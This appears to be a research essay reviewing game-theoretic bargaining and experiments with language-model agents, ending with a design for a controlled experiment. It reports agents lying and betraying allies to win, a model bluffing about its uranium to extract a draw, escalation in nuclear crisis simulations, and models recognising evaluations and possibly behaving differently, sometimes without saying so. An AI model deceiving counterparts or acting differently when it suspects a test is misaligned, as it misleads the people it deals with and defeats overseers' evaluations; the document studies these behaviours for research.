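A fights, even though B would give up everything it has today to avoid a fight. Both would prefer the deal in the last row. But when the second period comes, A's only alternative to B's offer will be a fight worth 20, so B will gain by giving A 20 instead of the 40 it promised. If B could bind itself to its promises, any deal that gives A a total between 130 and 150 would suit both sides.

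A fights only if its later chance of winning is below 0.4. If that chance fell only to 0.45, B would have to offer A 35 in the second period, and A could get up to 135 through peace. B could therefore also keep the peace by irreversibly giving up some of its future strength now.

### Why a longer future can help or hurt

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a longer future makes cooperation easier. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one later round of punishment is enough to cancel the gain from defecting. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the players expect at least one more round on average, which requires a chance of at least one half that each round is followed by another. Models respond to some of this incentive, since repetition raised the average cooperation score in CoopEval from 0.07 to 0.59.

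When power is shifting, a longer future can cause a war. If A and B had only the first period's 100 units to divide, they would have the usual bargaining range and no reason to fight. They fight because there is a second period in which A will be weak.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley tested this effect on 72 students with a game Fearon had proposed. In each period, a rising player offers a declining player a share of a resource worth 1. If the declining player accepts, they divide the resource that way and have a fixed chance of reaching another period. If it refuses, they fight, each player's payoff falls by 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. The declining player would win with probability 0.7 in the first period and 0.3 in every later one, like A.

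Let *δ* be the chance of another period, *c* the declining player's cost of fighting, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the rising player's chances of winning in the first period and afterwards. The declining player does better by fighting, even if it could have the whole resource in the first period, when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

With Tingley's numbers, war is unavoidable whenever *δ* is above one half. By coincidence, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above becomes worthwhile at the same point. A 70 percent chance of another round can therefore make war unavoidable in this game, even though it can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

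Half of the students played with a 70 percent chance of another period and half with a 30 percent chance. At 70 percent, the game lasts 3.3 periods on average. Fighting at once is then worth 2.13 to the declining player, while peace is worth at most 1.56. At 30 percent, fighting is worth 0.80 and peace up to 1.07, so an offer of about 0.73 in the first period should be enough. Each student met every other student in the session once, and then they all went through the experiment again. They rejected these shares of first-period offers:

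| | 70% chance of another period | 30% chance of another period |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 54% | 55% |
| All offers, second time through | 63% | 51% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, first time through | 43% | 24% |
| Offers of at least 0.7, second time through | 61% | 35% |

The generous offers are the better test, because a declining player should reject a low offer in either version. When offers were generous, the longer future made war much more common, and the gap grew as the students gained experience. The theory predicts that they would reject every offer in the first column and accept any offer above 0.73 in the second, but their behaviour was much less clear-cut. The players making the offers also offered too little. In the 30 percent version they offered 0.63 on average the second time through, which helps explain why so many disputes ended in war when none needed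 to.

Understanding the game better may lead to more war. Tingley also gave the 70 percent version to students in a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on repeated games. Those who had heard the lecture made higher offers and rejected offers about 9 percentage points more often, although the difference in rejections could be due to chance. Language models have presumably been trained on a lot of game theory, so they might behave more like the students who had heard the lecture. Nobody seems to have tested them on this game. Existing experiments with language models either repeat a game in which strength never changes or let strength change in a game too complicated to isolate its effect.

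### Do models notice how long the game will last?

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, studied the first kind of game. They described a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in neutral language, calling the two actions L and R. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They used these answers, rather than whole games, to work out each model's strategy and how it would do against any opponent.

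All five models were cooperative when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". Four always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. Pal and colleagues then told the models that each round had a 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent chance of being the last. Players should be less forgiving when the game is likely to end sooner, but only two models changed roughly as expected. Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 cooperated less after it had exploited the other player and after mutual defection. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B played the same way regardless of the chance that the game would end.

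Gemini and GPT-5 adapted their strategies in the right direction, but neither model's strategy formed a Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself once the game had any chance of ending. Llama's fixed strategy formed one at every level of that chance tested. It cooperated until somebody defected and then never cooperated again, which is harsh enough to deter defection even when the chance of another round is only one half.

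Claude's fixed strategy was more forgiving, and an opponent could exploit it. It defected after being exploited but cooperated again after both players defected. An opponent that always defects therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as steady cooperation, but the higher payoff comes first. If each round has a 50 percent chance of being the last, the defector expects 7.3 points in total and a cooperator expects 6.

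In another test, the models played each other for ten rounds. When the prompt specified *at least* ten rounds, they all cooperated throughout. If the number is *exactly* ten, a selfish player should defect in the last round, because nobody can punish it afterwards. If both players expect that, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same argument, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. When the prompt specified exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in the last round. The other four models cooperated to the end, giving up the extra points they could have gained by defecting in the last round.

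This cooperation depends heavily on the prompt. When Pal and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to maximise their own points, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected. Most of the bargaining experiments give similar instructions, so cooperation under the neutral prompt is a poor guide to how agents would behave in them.

### A game that ends with the first attack

A known ending produced very different results in Chupilkin's game, where two agents repeatedly choose to attack or do nothing. An agent does best by launching a surprise attack and worst by suffering one, and any attack ends the game. The experiment stops after ten peaceful periods, but in the basic version the agents don't know how many periods there will be.

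Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling two agents that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages that did not bind them. Four models played each version 20 times, always against copies of themselves, for a total of 80 games per version. War broke out in these percentages of games:

| | Basic game | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
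|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All models** | **65** | **81.3** | **100** | **42.5** |
| Agents that attacked, as a percentage of all agents | 49.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 25.6 |

The last row matters because one attack is enough to start a war. A third agent would make war more likely even if each agent were as peaceful as before, because more agents could attack. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, so the agents themselves became more aggressive. Messages cut the number of attackers almost in half, from 79 to 41, but the number of wars fell only from 52 to 34 because most of the remaining wars had a single attacker.

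The reason messages helped is less clear. An agent could read a message only in the period after it was sent, so no agent had read anything when it made its first choice. Yet 51 wars began in the first period of the basic game, compared with 33 in the version with messages. Most of the improvement must have come from the agents' knowing that they would be able to talk, or from the way the prompt described this, rather than from anything they said to each other. In later periods, some agents tried to establish rules. One GPT-5 agent promised never to attack without announcing it a round ahead, though nothing in the game enforced that promise.

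Telling the agents when the game would end led to war every time, even with Claude Sonnet, which never fought in the basic game. Many agents gave the backward-induction argument in their written reasoning, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. GPT-5 played in both this experiment and Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, where it defected only in the last round.

The rules probably explain much of the difference. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects in the first round faces nine rounds of possible retaliation. An attack ends Chupilkin's game, so the agents can reward each other by letting the peace continue but cannot retaliate, much like Fearon's gunslingers.

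The prompt also doesn't specify how much future peace is worth, because it ranks the four outcomes without giving numbers or indicating whether payoffs add up across periods. A model could take the ranking to describe how the whole game ends, in which case attacking would be better whatever the other agent did. If payoffs do add up, a known end may or may not lead to immediate war, depending on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent yields 5, peace yields 3 and mutual attack yields 1, and an agent expects both sides to attack in period 10. If its opponent is peaceful in period 9, the agent gets 5 by attacking in that period and 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting. If the surprise attack yielded only 3.5, waiting would be better. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how they filled in the missing numbers.

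The experiment shows how models respond to the threat of a first strike and to knowing when the game will end. It does not test whether they would start a war to stop a rival from overtaking them, because no resources carry over between periods and neither side grows stronger.

### Resources that carry over

Some experiments use resources that last without making their owners stronger. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier simulation, GovSim, in which agents share a fishery or a pasture that they can exhaust. Most models failed to preserve it, mainly because they did not reason about the long-term effects of what they took. The paper also introduces a new simulation in which one agent has the right to take everything left in the pool. This makes the agents unequal, but the advantage comes from the rules rather than from bargaining well.

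In territory games, a player's strength depends on what it holds. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) explains that in the board game Diplomacy, the number of supply centres a country controls determines how many military units it can keep. A player who lets a neighbour take a centre may therefore face another army the next year. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each negotiation, the agent summarises what it agreed to and privately states whether it intends to keep its word. Researchers could use these notes to distinguish planned betrayals from agreements the agent lost track of.

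In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simpler game of this kind, based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and the first to control two secretly assigned regions wins. Each player receives two new troops per turn, plus two more for every region it holds. Players can negotiate in private, but nothing enforces their deals. They can also place up to two troops per turn on another player's territory as support. They cannot use these troops for themselves, so giving support doesn't directly weaken them, but it makes a rival stronger.

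Six models played as agents, and 40 people each played between one and six games against three of them. From the same 82 starting positions, the people won 41.5 percent of games, while randomly assigned language-model agents won 22 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did about as well as the people. The agents gave strength away more freely than the people did, promising support an average of 0.38 times per deal, compared with 0.06 times for the people.

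O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's instructions at a time and ran games from 162 starting positions:

| Change to the agent | Games won | Agreements it kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – |
| Deals with only one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% |
| Seeks more support from others | 30.9% | – |
| Uses deception when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% |

The agents gained a lot from dealing with each other even though no deal was binding. An agent told to stay with one partner kept its word more often, which fits the idea that repeated dealings encourage honesty. It also won less often, though that difference may be due to chance. Agents benefited from deception, partly because only one player can win, and a betrayal that completes a player's objective ends the game before the victim can respond. In one game, an agent forgave an ally's earlier betrayal, or pretended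 to, accepted the ally's support for several turns, and then betrayed it to win.

The game therefore combines both effects of repetition, but the published comparisons do not separate them because regions bring extra troops in every version. If O'Neill and colleagues had also run games without those extra troops, they could have seen whether agents broke more promises or attacked earlier when a rival was about to grow.

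### Can a ceasefire make things worse?

In Ricci's war game, players can agree to a binding ceasefire, but the balance of power can still shift while it lasts. Each uranium mine yields one unit per turn towards the 25 needed for a bomb. The ceasefire prevents conventional attacks for three turns, but both sides can keep mining. Either can still launch a bomb, though doing so during the ceasefire takes an extra 6 uranium.

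Suppose one player has two uranium mines and gains 6 units during the ceasefire, while the second has one mine and gains 3. The second player cannot send tanks to destroy the first player's mines during the ceasefire. Like A, the second player may be better off fighting while it still can. A promise not to attack does little for a declining player unless the promise also covers growth or lasts past the point where the other side becomes stronger.

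The models accepted only three of 46 ceasefires, and Ricci suggests that they were responding to this danger. But they also accepted only one of 14 offers of peace and three of 59 demands to surrender, so they may simply have refused almost all proposals regardless of the danger. A better test would compare how often the faster-growing and slower-growing sides accepted ceasefires.

The one agreed peace is odd in this light, because DeepSeek V4 Pro settled for a draw when it probably could have won. It had 24 uranium, one unit short of a bomb, and its advantage over GLM 5.2, which had 11, was growing. DeepSeek told GLM that it had 25 and could launch, and the threat persuaded GLM to accept a draw.

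### Rising and declining powers in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the balance of territory carried over between turns.

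Some of the scenarios set a rising power against a declining one. In every one of these games, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted or an opportunity closed. This resembles A's reasoning for fighting, but the models may have been following the story they were given rather than working out which side benefits from delay. The scenario text included a warning to the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, and a Claude agent cited that warning as a reason to attack. The rising powers also escalated faster, whereas in the example with A and B, the rising side has the most to gain from waiting, since B gets 80 through peace and only 50 from war.

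During the tournament, the models never chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most conciliatory action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. If agents behaved this way in the two-period dispute, B would never offer to give up the first period's resources, and even a modest shift in power could lead to war.

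Results here also differed between games with and without deadlines. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with one. Its median peak escalation level was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2's change resembles what Chupilkin found in games with a known end, but Payne's deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

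Small details of the set-up can also affect how much models escalate in such simulations. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, ran a 14-day war game with a small model, Mistral 7B. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its output less random lowered the score by 48 percent. A single war rate is therefore weak evidence of how aggressive a model is. To show that shifting power causes war, researchers would need to hold the prompt and the story fixed while changing only how strong each side will be later.

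## How could one experiment combine these features and show which one matters?

Each experiment so far used its own game, prompts and models, so a difference between two results could come from any of these. Researchers could avoid this problem by using a single game and turning each feature on or off. The game should be simple enough to solve by hand, because we can only identify the cause of a fight if we know whether the two sides had a reason to fight.

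### The game

Suppose A holds seven tiles of land and B holds three. Each tile yields 10 points a round, and the game lasts two rounds. In each round, A offers B a share of the total 100-point harvest, and B accepts or fights. Each side loses 10 points in a fight, and the winner collects everything from then on. Land changes hands only through a fight. B would win a first-round fight with probability 0.7 in the half of the games where it is strong, and with probability 0.3 in the half where it is weak.

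The agents first exchange up to six messages. Each then writes a short program that makes its decisions in both rounds, and neither can change its program afterwards. The researchers control four switches:

- *Contracts.* A's first offer can also fix the split in the second round, and if B accepts, the environment carries out both parts. With the switch off, A can promise the same thing in a message, but its program may later offer something else.
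- *Private strength.* Only B learns whether it is strong, and A knows only that the odds are even. With the switch off, both know.
- *Readable programs.* Each program receives the other's code and can test how it would respond to an offer. The environment keeps B's strength outside the code, so that this switch does not also reveal B's secret.
- *Growing strength.* In the second round, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the land. A strong B therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.3, while a weak B stays at 0.3. With the switch off, B's first chance applies in both rounds.

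### What theory predicts

If A and B fight immediately, a strong B expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 points over the two rounds, and a weak B expects 50. A expects 50 against a strong B and 130 against a weak one.

If strength is public and fixed, A can give a strong B 70 points in the first round and 60 in the second, and neither side gains by fighting. If strength grows with land, a strong B is in the same position as the declining side in the earlier two-period dispute. Peace is then worth at most 120 points to B (100 now and 20 later), so B fights unless a contract guarantees it 40 later. Both sides would prefer that contract to fighting.

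If B's strength is private, A again does better by gambling on a low offer. A contract that gives every B 130 points leaves A with 70. An offer of 50 leaves A with 150 if B is weak and 50 if B is strong, or 100 on average, so A offers 50 and every strong B fights. Without contracts the payoffs differ slightly, but gambling is still better for A.

With hidden programs, these are the predicted shares of games that end in a fight:

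| B's strength | No contracts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | 0% | 0% |
| Public and growing | 50% | 0% |
| Private and fixed | 50% | 50% |
| Private and growing | 50% | 50% |

Comparing the first and third rows shows the effect of private information. The second row shows the commitment problem, because contracts should end all the fighting there. The other rows serve as controls. If contracts also reduced fighting in the third row, they would be having some effect besides solving a commitment problem, such as prompting the agents to plan more carefully.

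Readable programs should matter most in the second row. When programs are hidden, B gains nothing by writing one that refuses 20 points in the second round, because A cannot see the threat. When programs are readable, A can submit one that B can see will pay B 40 in the second round, which binds A as a contract would. Peace is then possible but not certain because, as Duclaux and colleagues note, an equilibrium in which nobody randomises carries over from the ordinary game to the open-source version, since players can submit programs that ignore each other's code.

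Reading each other's code could also cause fights in the first row, where there should be none. If A's program never gives a strong B more than 135 points and B's program never takes less than 145, they fight. In the private rows, reading code cannot rule out fights, because A would get only 70 points from guaranteed peace but averages 90 by fighting everybody.

Two further versions would show whether the agents respond to the numbers or to the story. In the first, A and B hold five tiles each. A strong B's chance falls only to 0.5, A can satisfy that B with 90 points now and 40 later, and theory predicts peace. If just as many games still ended in war, the agents would be reacting just to the mention of growing strength. In the second, each side loses 50 points in a fight. A strong B expects only 90 points from fighting. A keeps 110 by giving every B 90 but averages only 100 by gambling,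 so there should be no fights in any row of the table.

### What makes a promise binding?

In this design, the environment transfers the points, so A cannot break a contract. By contrast, in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on game theory, devices such as a binding legal agreement exist only as text in the prompt, so a model that keeps its word may be following a suggestion. The combined experiment could add a third setting, in which the prompt calls A's promise binding but the environment lets A break it. If that setting reduced fighting as much as real contracts did, the wording would explain the effect.

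The setting with no contracts also needs care, because models differ in how they treat announcements. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents write a private plan, announce an action and then act, in six games of ten rounds each. Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in one game and broke 61.9 percent in another. When the researchers mixed models, some treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding, and the resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

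The number of broken promises is a poor measure of harm. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7 percent of their announcements and Llama 4 Maverick groups broke 98.4 percent. The GPT agents ordered expensive meals and earned 2.00 points each, the equilibrium payoff. The Llama agents announced expensive orders but chose cheap ones, and earned 2.99.

The order of commitments also matters. If B submitted its program first and A could see it, B could demand almost 150 points, so there should be fewer fights than with simultaneous programs but very unequal deals. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives a theoretical example in which one player has information and the other acts on it. Without commitments, their combined payoff is always 6. When both commit to payments at the same time, it can fall to 5 or less. Letting the informed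 player commit first restores that player's guaranteed minimum, although the combined payoff may still be below its maximum. Simultaneous submission is the better default here because it allows the programs to make incompatible demands, and a smaller set of games could test each order.

When agents can read each other's programs, the environment should run exactly the code it shows. It should also record whether each program tests the other, since the models in CodeClash did not always open code they could read.

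### Copies or different models?

Many experiments pair a model with itself, which is convenient but can skew results in either direction. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), which covers about 53,000 games, found that copies tend to make the same choice. This helps in games where players must match and hurts in games where exactly one must yield. Copies may also cooperate because they treat each other as copies. Kundu and colleagues found that three models cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so the prompt should not include anything about who the other player is.

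Self-play can also hide how fragile cooperation is. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which six players contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the pool misses its target. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one copy, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round.

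The main comparisons should therefore use pairs of different models, with self-play as a separate condition. Each pair should also play with the roles swapped, because roles A and B are unequal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, swapping which company's model was the seller moved 7 to 18 percent of the surplus from one side to the other. Zhu and Cui (2026) use both different-model pairs and self-play in *PieArena*, a benchmark of realistic business negotiations, and correct their rankings for role asymmetries.

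### What to measure

The main outcome is the rate of conflict, the share of games that end in a fight. The surplus lost is the total number of points that fighting destroys. Each fight destroys 20 points in the standard game and 100 when each side loses 50 by fighting, so the surplus lost can rise even if the rate of conflict falls.

To count incompatible demands, the researchers can ask each agent, before it writes its program, for the lowest total it would accept, and hide the answer from the other agent. If the two minimums add up to more than 200 points, no deal can satisfy both agents. If they add up to less and the agents still fight, they have missed a deal that both would have accepted. A fallback such as a safe Pareto improvement addresses the first failure, while better communication may be enough for the second.

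Researchers can measure each side's gain by subtracting what it could expect from fighting at the start from what it receives. A strong B expects 130 points from fighting, so it gains 10 if it receives 140, and A also gains 10. After a fight, the analysis should use each side's expected payoff and ignore who won. This removes noise without changing the averages, and Huynh and colleagues do the same with their lottery. Researchers should also count the games in which both sides gain, as Wyse and colleagues do, because a contract can raise the total while helping only one side.

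### Misunderstanding or strategy?

A strong B may fight because it compared 130 points with 120 or because it misread the rules. Researchers can first check for misreading with comprehension questions, given before play and in separate conversations so that they do not coach the agents. The questions can cover what each type of B expects from fighting and what it will be able to get in the second round.

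A model can answer questions about payoffs correctly without acting on those answers. Huynh and colleagues asked five models which of two plans paid better at different levels of risk. Three answered mostly correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but kept contributing almost the same amount in the game.

A scripted opponent lets researchers test how well an agent plays, because they can work out the best reply. Suppose that strength is growing and a scripted A offers 100 points in the first round and 20 in the second. A strong B should fight and a weak B should accept. To test A, researchers can script B to accept any deal that is at least as good as fighting, and tell A that B is strong with probability 0.9. With contracts available, the low offer averages 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 150 = 60 points, less than the 70 that A gets by offering 130. An agent that makes the low offer when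 B is equally likely to be strong or weak should therefore switch to offering 130. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,000 games against their own scripted opponents. Models played perfectly in 186, and in all of those the best reply was to contribute an equal share, which most of the models tended to do anyway.

The third check is to count deals that are worse than fighting. Fighting is worth 130 points to a strong B, so it is hard to explain as strategy why B would sign a contract for 110. Without contracts, though, a strong B may accept 100 points because A has promised another 40, and then receive only 20 of those. Researchers should count such cases separately, because B fell below 130 by trusting A.

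Private plans help to separate the remaining cases. In the games where Shi and colleagues saw the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches were in the agents' plans beforehand. In a game where one player must take a loss for the group, only 4.5 percent of GPT-5.2's breaches were in its plans, so most seem to have been decided on the spot. But a plan is itself text that a model generates, and it may not reflect what produces the action. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) isolates the decision to break a promise by assigning the agents their announcements, so that every model has the same incentive to break them.

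When strength is private, researchers should also ask A to estimate the probability that B is strong, before and after the messages. *Mind or Message?* (2026) found that negotiating agents correctly predicted their partner's stated belief about them 72.5 percent of the time, but that the partner's belief was correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Similarly, A may give in to a weak B if it simply adopts B's claims.

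### How many games?

Suppose that real agents fight in 40 percent of games without contracts and in 25 percent with them. The researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size, the number of games needed in each is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 150

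The first bracket contains the standard values for a 5 percent test and 80 percent power. The second measures how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Testing all 16 versions would therefore take 2,400 games for each pair of models. With 80 games per version, as Chupilkin used, the chance of detecting this difference would be only slightly above 50 percent.

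Pooling the versions would take fewer games but could hide which features matter. Averaged over the four rows of the table, contracts should lower conflict from 37.5 to 25 percent, but the whole effect comes from one row. To show that contracts help more when strength grows than when it is fixed, researchers have to compare two differences, which takes about 300 games per version, instead of the 150 needed for a simple comparison with an effect of the same size. If they plan four simple comparisons and tighten the significance threshold for each to 1.25 percent, they need about 210 games per version instead of 150.

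The formula assumes independent games, but a model that receives the same prompt 150 times may give nearly the same answer each time. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) studied a game in which a player should choose unpredictably between two actions. In one version, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first equally often, so the model chose each one exactly half the time, as if it were choosing at random.

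If 150 games use 15 prompts ten times each, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the games provide only as much information as 150 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 54 independent games. Giving every game its own prompt is better. Five background stories, five orders for the rules, three formats and two sets of labels make 150 combinations, and the researchers can use the same 150 in every version of the game. Prompts that share a story may still produce similar results, so the analysis should also check the results for each story separately.

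### Sensitivity to wording

The experiment also needs varied prompts because small changes in wording can outweigh the effects under study. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, told agents in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma to be strategic and maximise their payoff, using either a paragraph or a bulleted list with the same meaning. GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2, so testing one model's sensitivity to wording gives little information about another's.

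Labels and numbers matter too:

- *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger open models cooperated almost every time when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. With the names Circle and Square, their choices became a noisy mixture.
- In GT-HarmBench, adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario pushed models towards self-interested play.
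- *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed how often models cooperated, although it leaves the incentives unchanged. The size of the effect also varied with the language of the prompt, perhaps partly because the translations differed in wording.

The prompt must also state the goal. Huynh and colleagues tested models when there was no risk of losing anything, so any contribution was wasted. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave away 18.0 of its 40 units on average. When the prompt added that only the model's own final payoff mattered, it gave 0.3.

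Researchers cannot remove this sensitivity, but they can avoid mistaking it for the effect of a switch. They should run each prompt with the switch on and off, changing nothing else. Turning on contracts adds a paragraph to the rules, so the version without contracts should include a paragraph of similar length about something irrelevant, such as how the environment records messages. A result that holds for every story and format, and in several model families, is much stronger evidence than a larger average effect that comes from one format.

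### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being evaluated may play the way the researchers seem to want. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being evaluated in about 9 percent of transcripts in one alignment test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being evaluated so often.

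How often models mention being tested is only a lower bound on how often they recognise it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent, but the share in which they mentioned being tested unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. Evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In some studies, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, while another study found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

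Researchers also can't reliably find the affected games by reading the model's internal activity. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to print a special symbol when it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading its internal activity could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

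The combined experiment can instead randomly vary how much each game looks like a test. Half of the games could be openly abstract, and half could involve two companies' agents dividing capacity in a data centre. If contracts reduce fighting equally in both, the agents' recognition that they are being tested is a less likely explanation. The researchers could also randomly tell the agents that the interaction is an evaluation or a real deployment. Such statements can have a large effect. On one set of harmful requests, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained printed its symbol in 5.0 percent of responses normally and in 94.3 percent when the prompt described an evaluation.

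Labeling the agents' reasoning adds some detail. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated workplace, uses language models to flag reasoning that steps outside the story and then sort it by topic. In a game played for points, it is harmless for agents to notice that the game is artificial, but a problem if they reason about what the designers hope to see. Researchers should report how often each occurs but keep the flagged games in the main analysis. A switch that makes agents reason for longer may also produce more flags, and dropping those games would then make the groups no longer comparable.

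## Do results from games played for points bear on disputes between advanced AI systems?

A well-controlled experiment can establish why one set of models fought in one game. Applying that result to a later dispute between advanced AI systems requires further argument, because those systems will be more capable, will have more at stake than points, and may have nobody to carry out their agreements.

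### Why the results might carry over

In the two-period dispute, A fights because fighting is worth 130 units to it and peace is worth at most 120. Any player that wants the units, understands the rules and can't get a binding promise has the same reason to fight, whether or not it is a language model and however intelligent it is. A more intelligent A might find a new way to bind B, but that would change the rules of the game.

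This argument supports the theory more than the experiments. We could have predicted play that matches the theory without running them, and the structure of the game gives no reason to expect later models to depart from the theory in the same ways as current ones. Such departures are common. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) studied a bluffing game and found that a bluffing rate fitted to each model predicted that model's other choices at least as well as any equilibrium theory they tried. Experiments are most useful where theory allows several outcomes or assumes a skill that agents may lack.

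Future systems may also inherit habits from present ones. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defect in single-round games even when they don't reason step by step, and speculate that this is because developers train such models on reasoning models' output. If that practice continues, later models could keep the habit. DiGiovanni raises a similar possibility about decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Attitudes to it don't correct themselves, so those of early AIs and their developers could affect whether later AIs accept safe Pareto improvements.

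The third argument is that a developer who discovers in a game that its agents sign bad contracts can retrain them before they control anything valuable. Such games are useful even if most results fail to transfer, because retraining agents unnecessarily does little harm. Wrongly trusting agents that behaved well in a game could do a great deal of harm, so good behaviour in a game deserves more suspicion than bad behaviour.

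### Where the games differ from real disputes

Experimenters usually write the agents' goal into the prompt, and changing that instruction can change the result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), models, like people, reject low offers unless told to act as purely rational maximisers. An advanced system whose aims came from its training might behave differently from both. But many agents in real disputes will take instructions from a company or government, so experiments with assigned goals are evidence about how those agents would behave. That reasoning does not extend to a system that pursues its own aims.

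Points are also worth nothing to a model once the game ends. Kundu and colleagues found no qualitative change when they multiplied every payoff by 3 or 10, although *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that scaling did affect cooperation. Neither test creates a real stake, because both change only the numbers in a prompt. But an agent that negotiates for a company doesn't own the company's money either. In both cases, it acts on a description of what somebody stands to gain or lose. The remaining difference is whether it treats the description as true, which it may not do if it recognises that it is being tested.

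The experimenters enforce contracts perfectly and for free, which no real court does. Under one contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 3 points. If the payment goes through only with probability *e*, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 3*e* on average, which is less than the 3 points from cooperating only when *e* is above two thirds. A payment of 10 points would lower that threshold to one fifth, but a party strong enough to block collection could ignore a payment of any size. Enforcement may also be expensive. The two players earn 4 more points in total when both cooperate than when both defect, so they would lose by using a contract that costs more than 4 points to enforce.

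Experiments with perfect enforcement are still informative as a best case. The prose contracts in CT-Bench left players stranded even though the game enforced them, so unreliable enforcement can't have been the cause. A contract that succeeds under these conditions shows only what agents could do if someone solved the enforcement problem.

Finally, developers replace models within months, and the newest models in many of these experiments already have successors. Old results are more useful when researchers compare several generations of models, because they can see which behaviour persists.

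### A market with real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained over real goods rather than points. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received $100 to spend. Their agents then advertised and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting the employees. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

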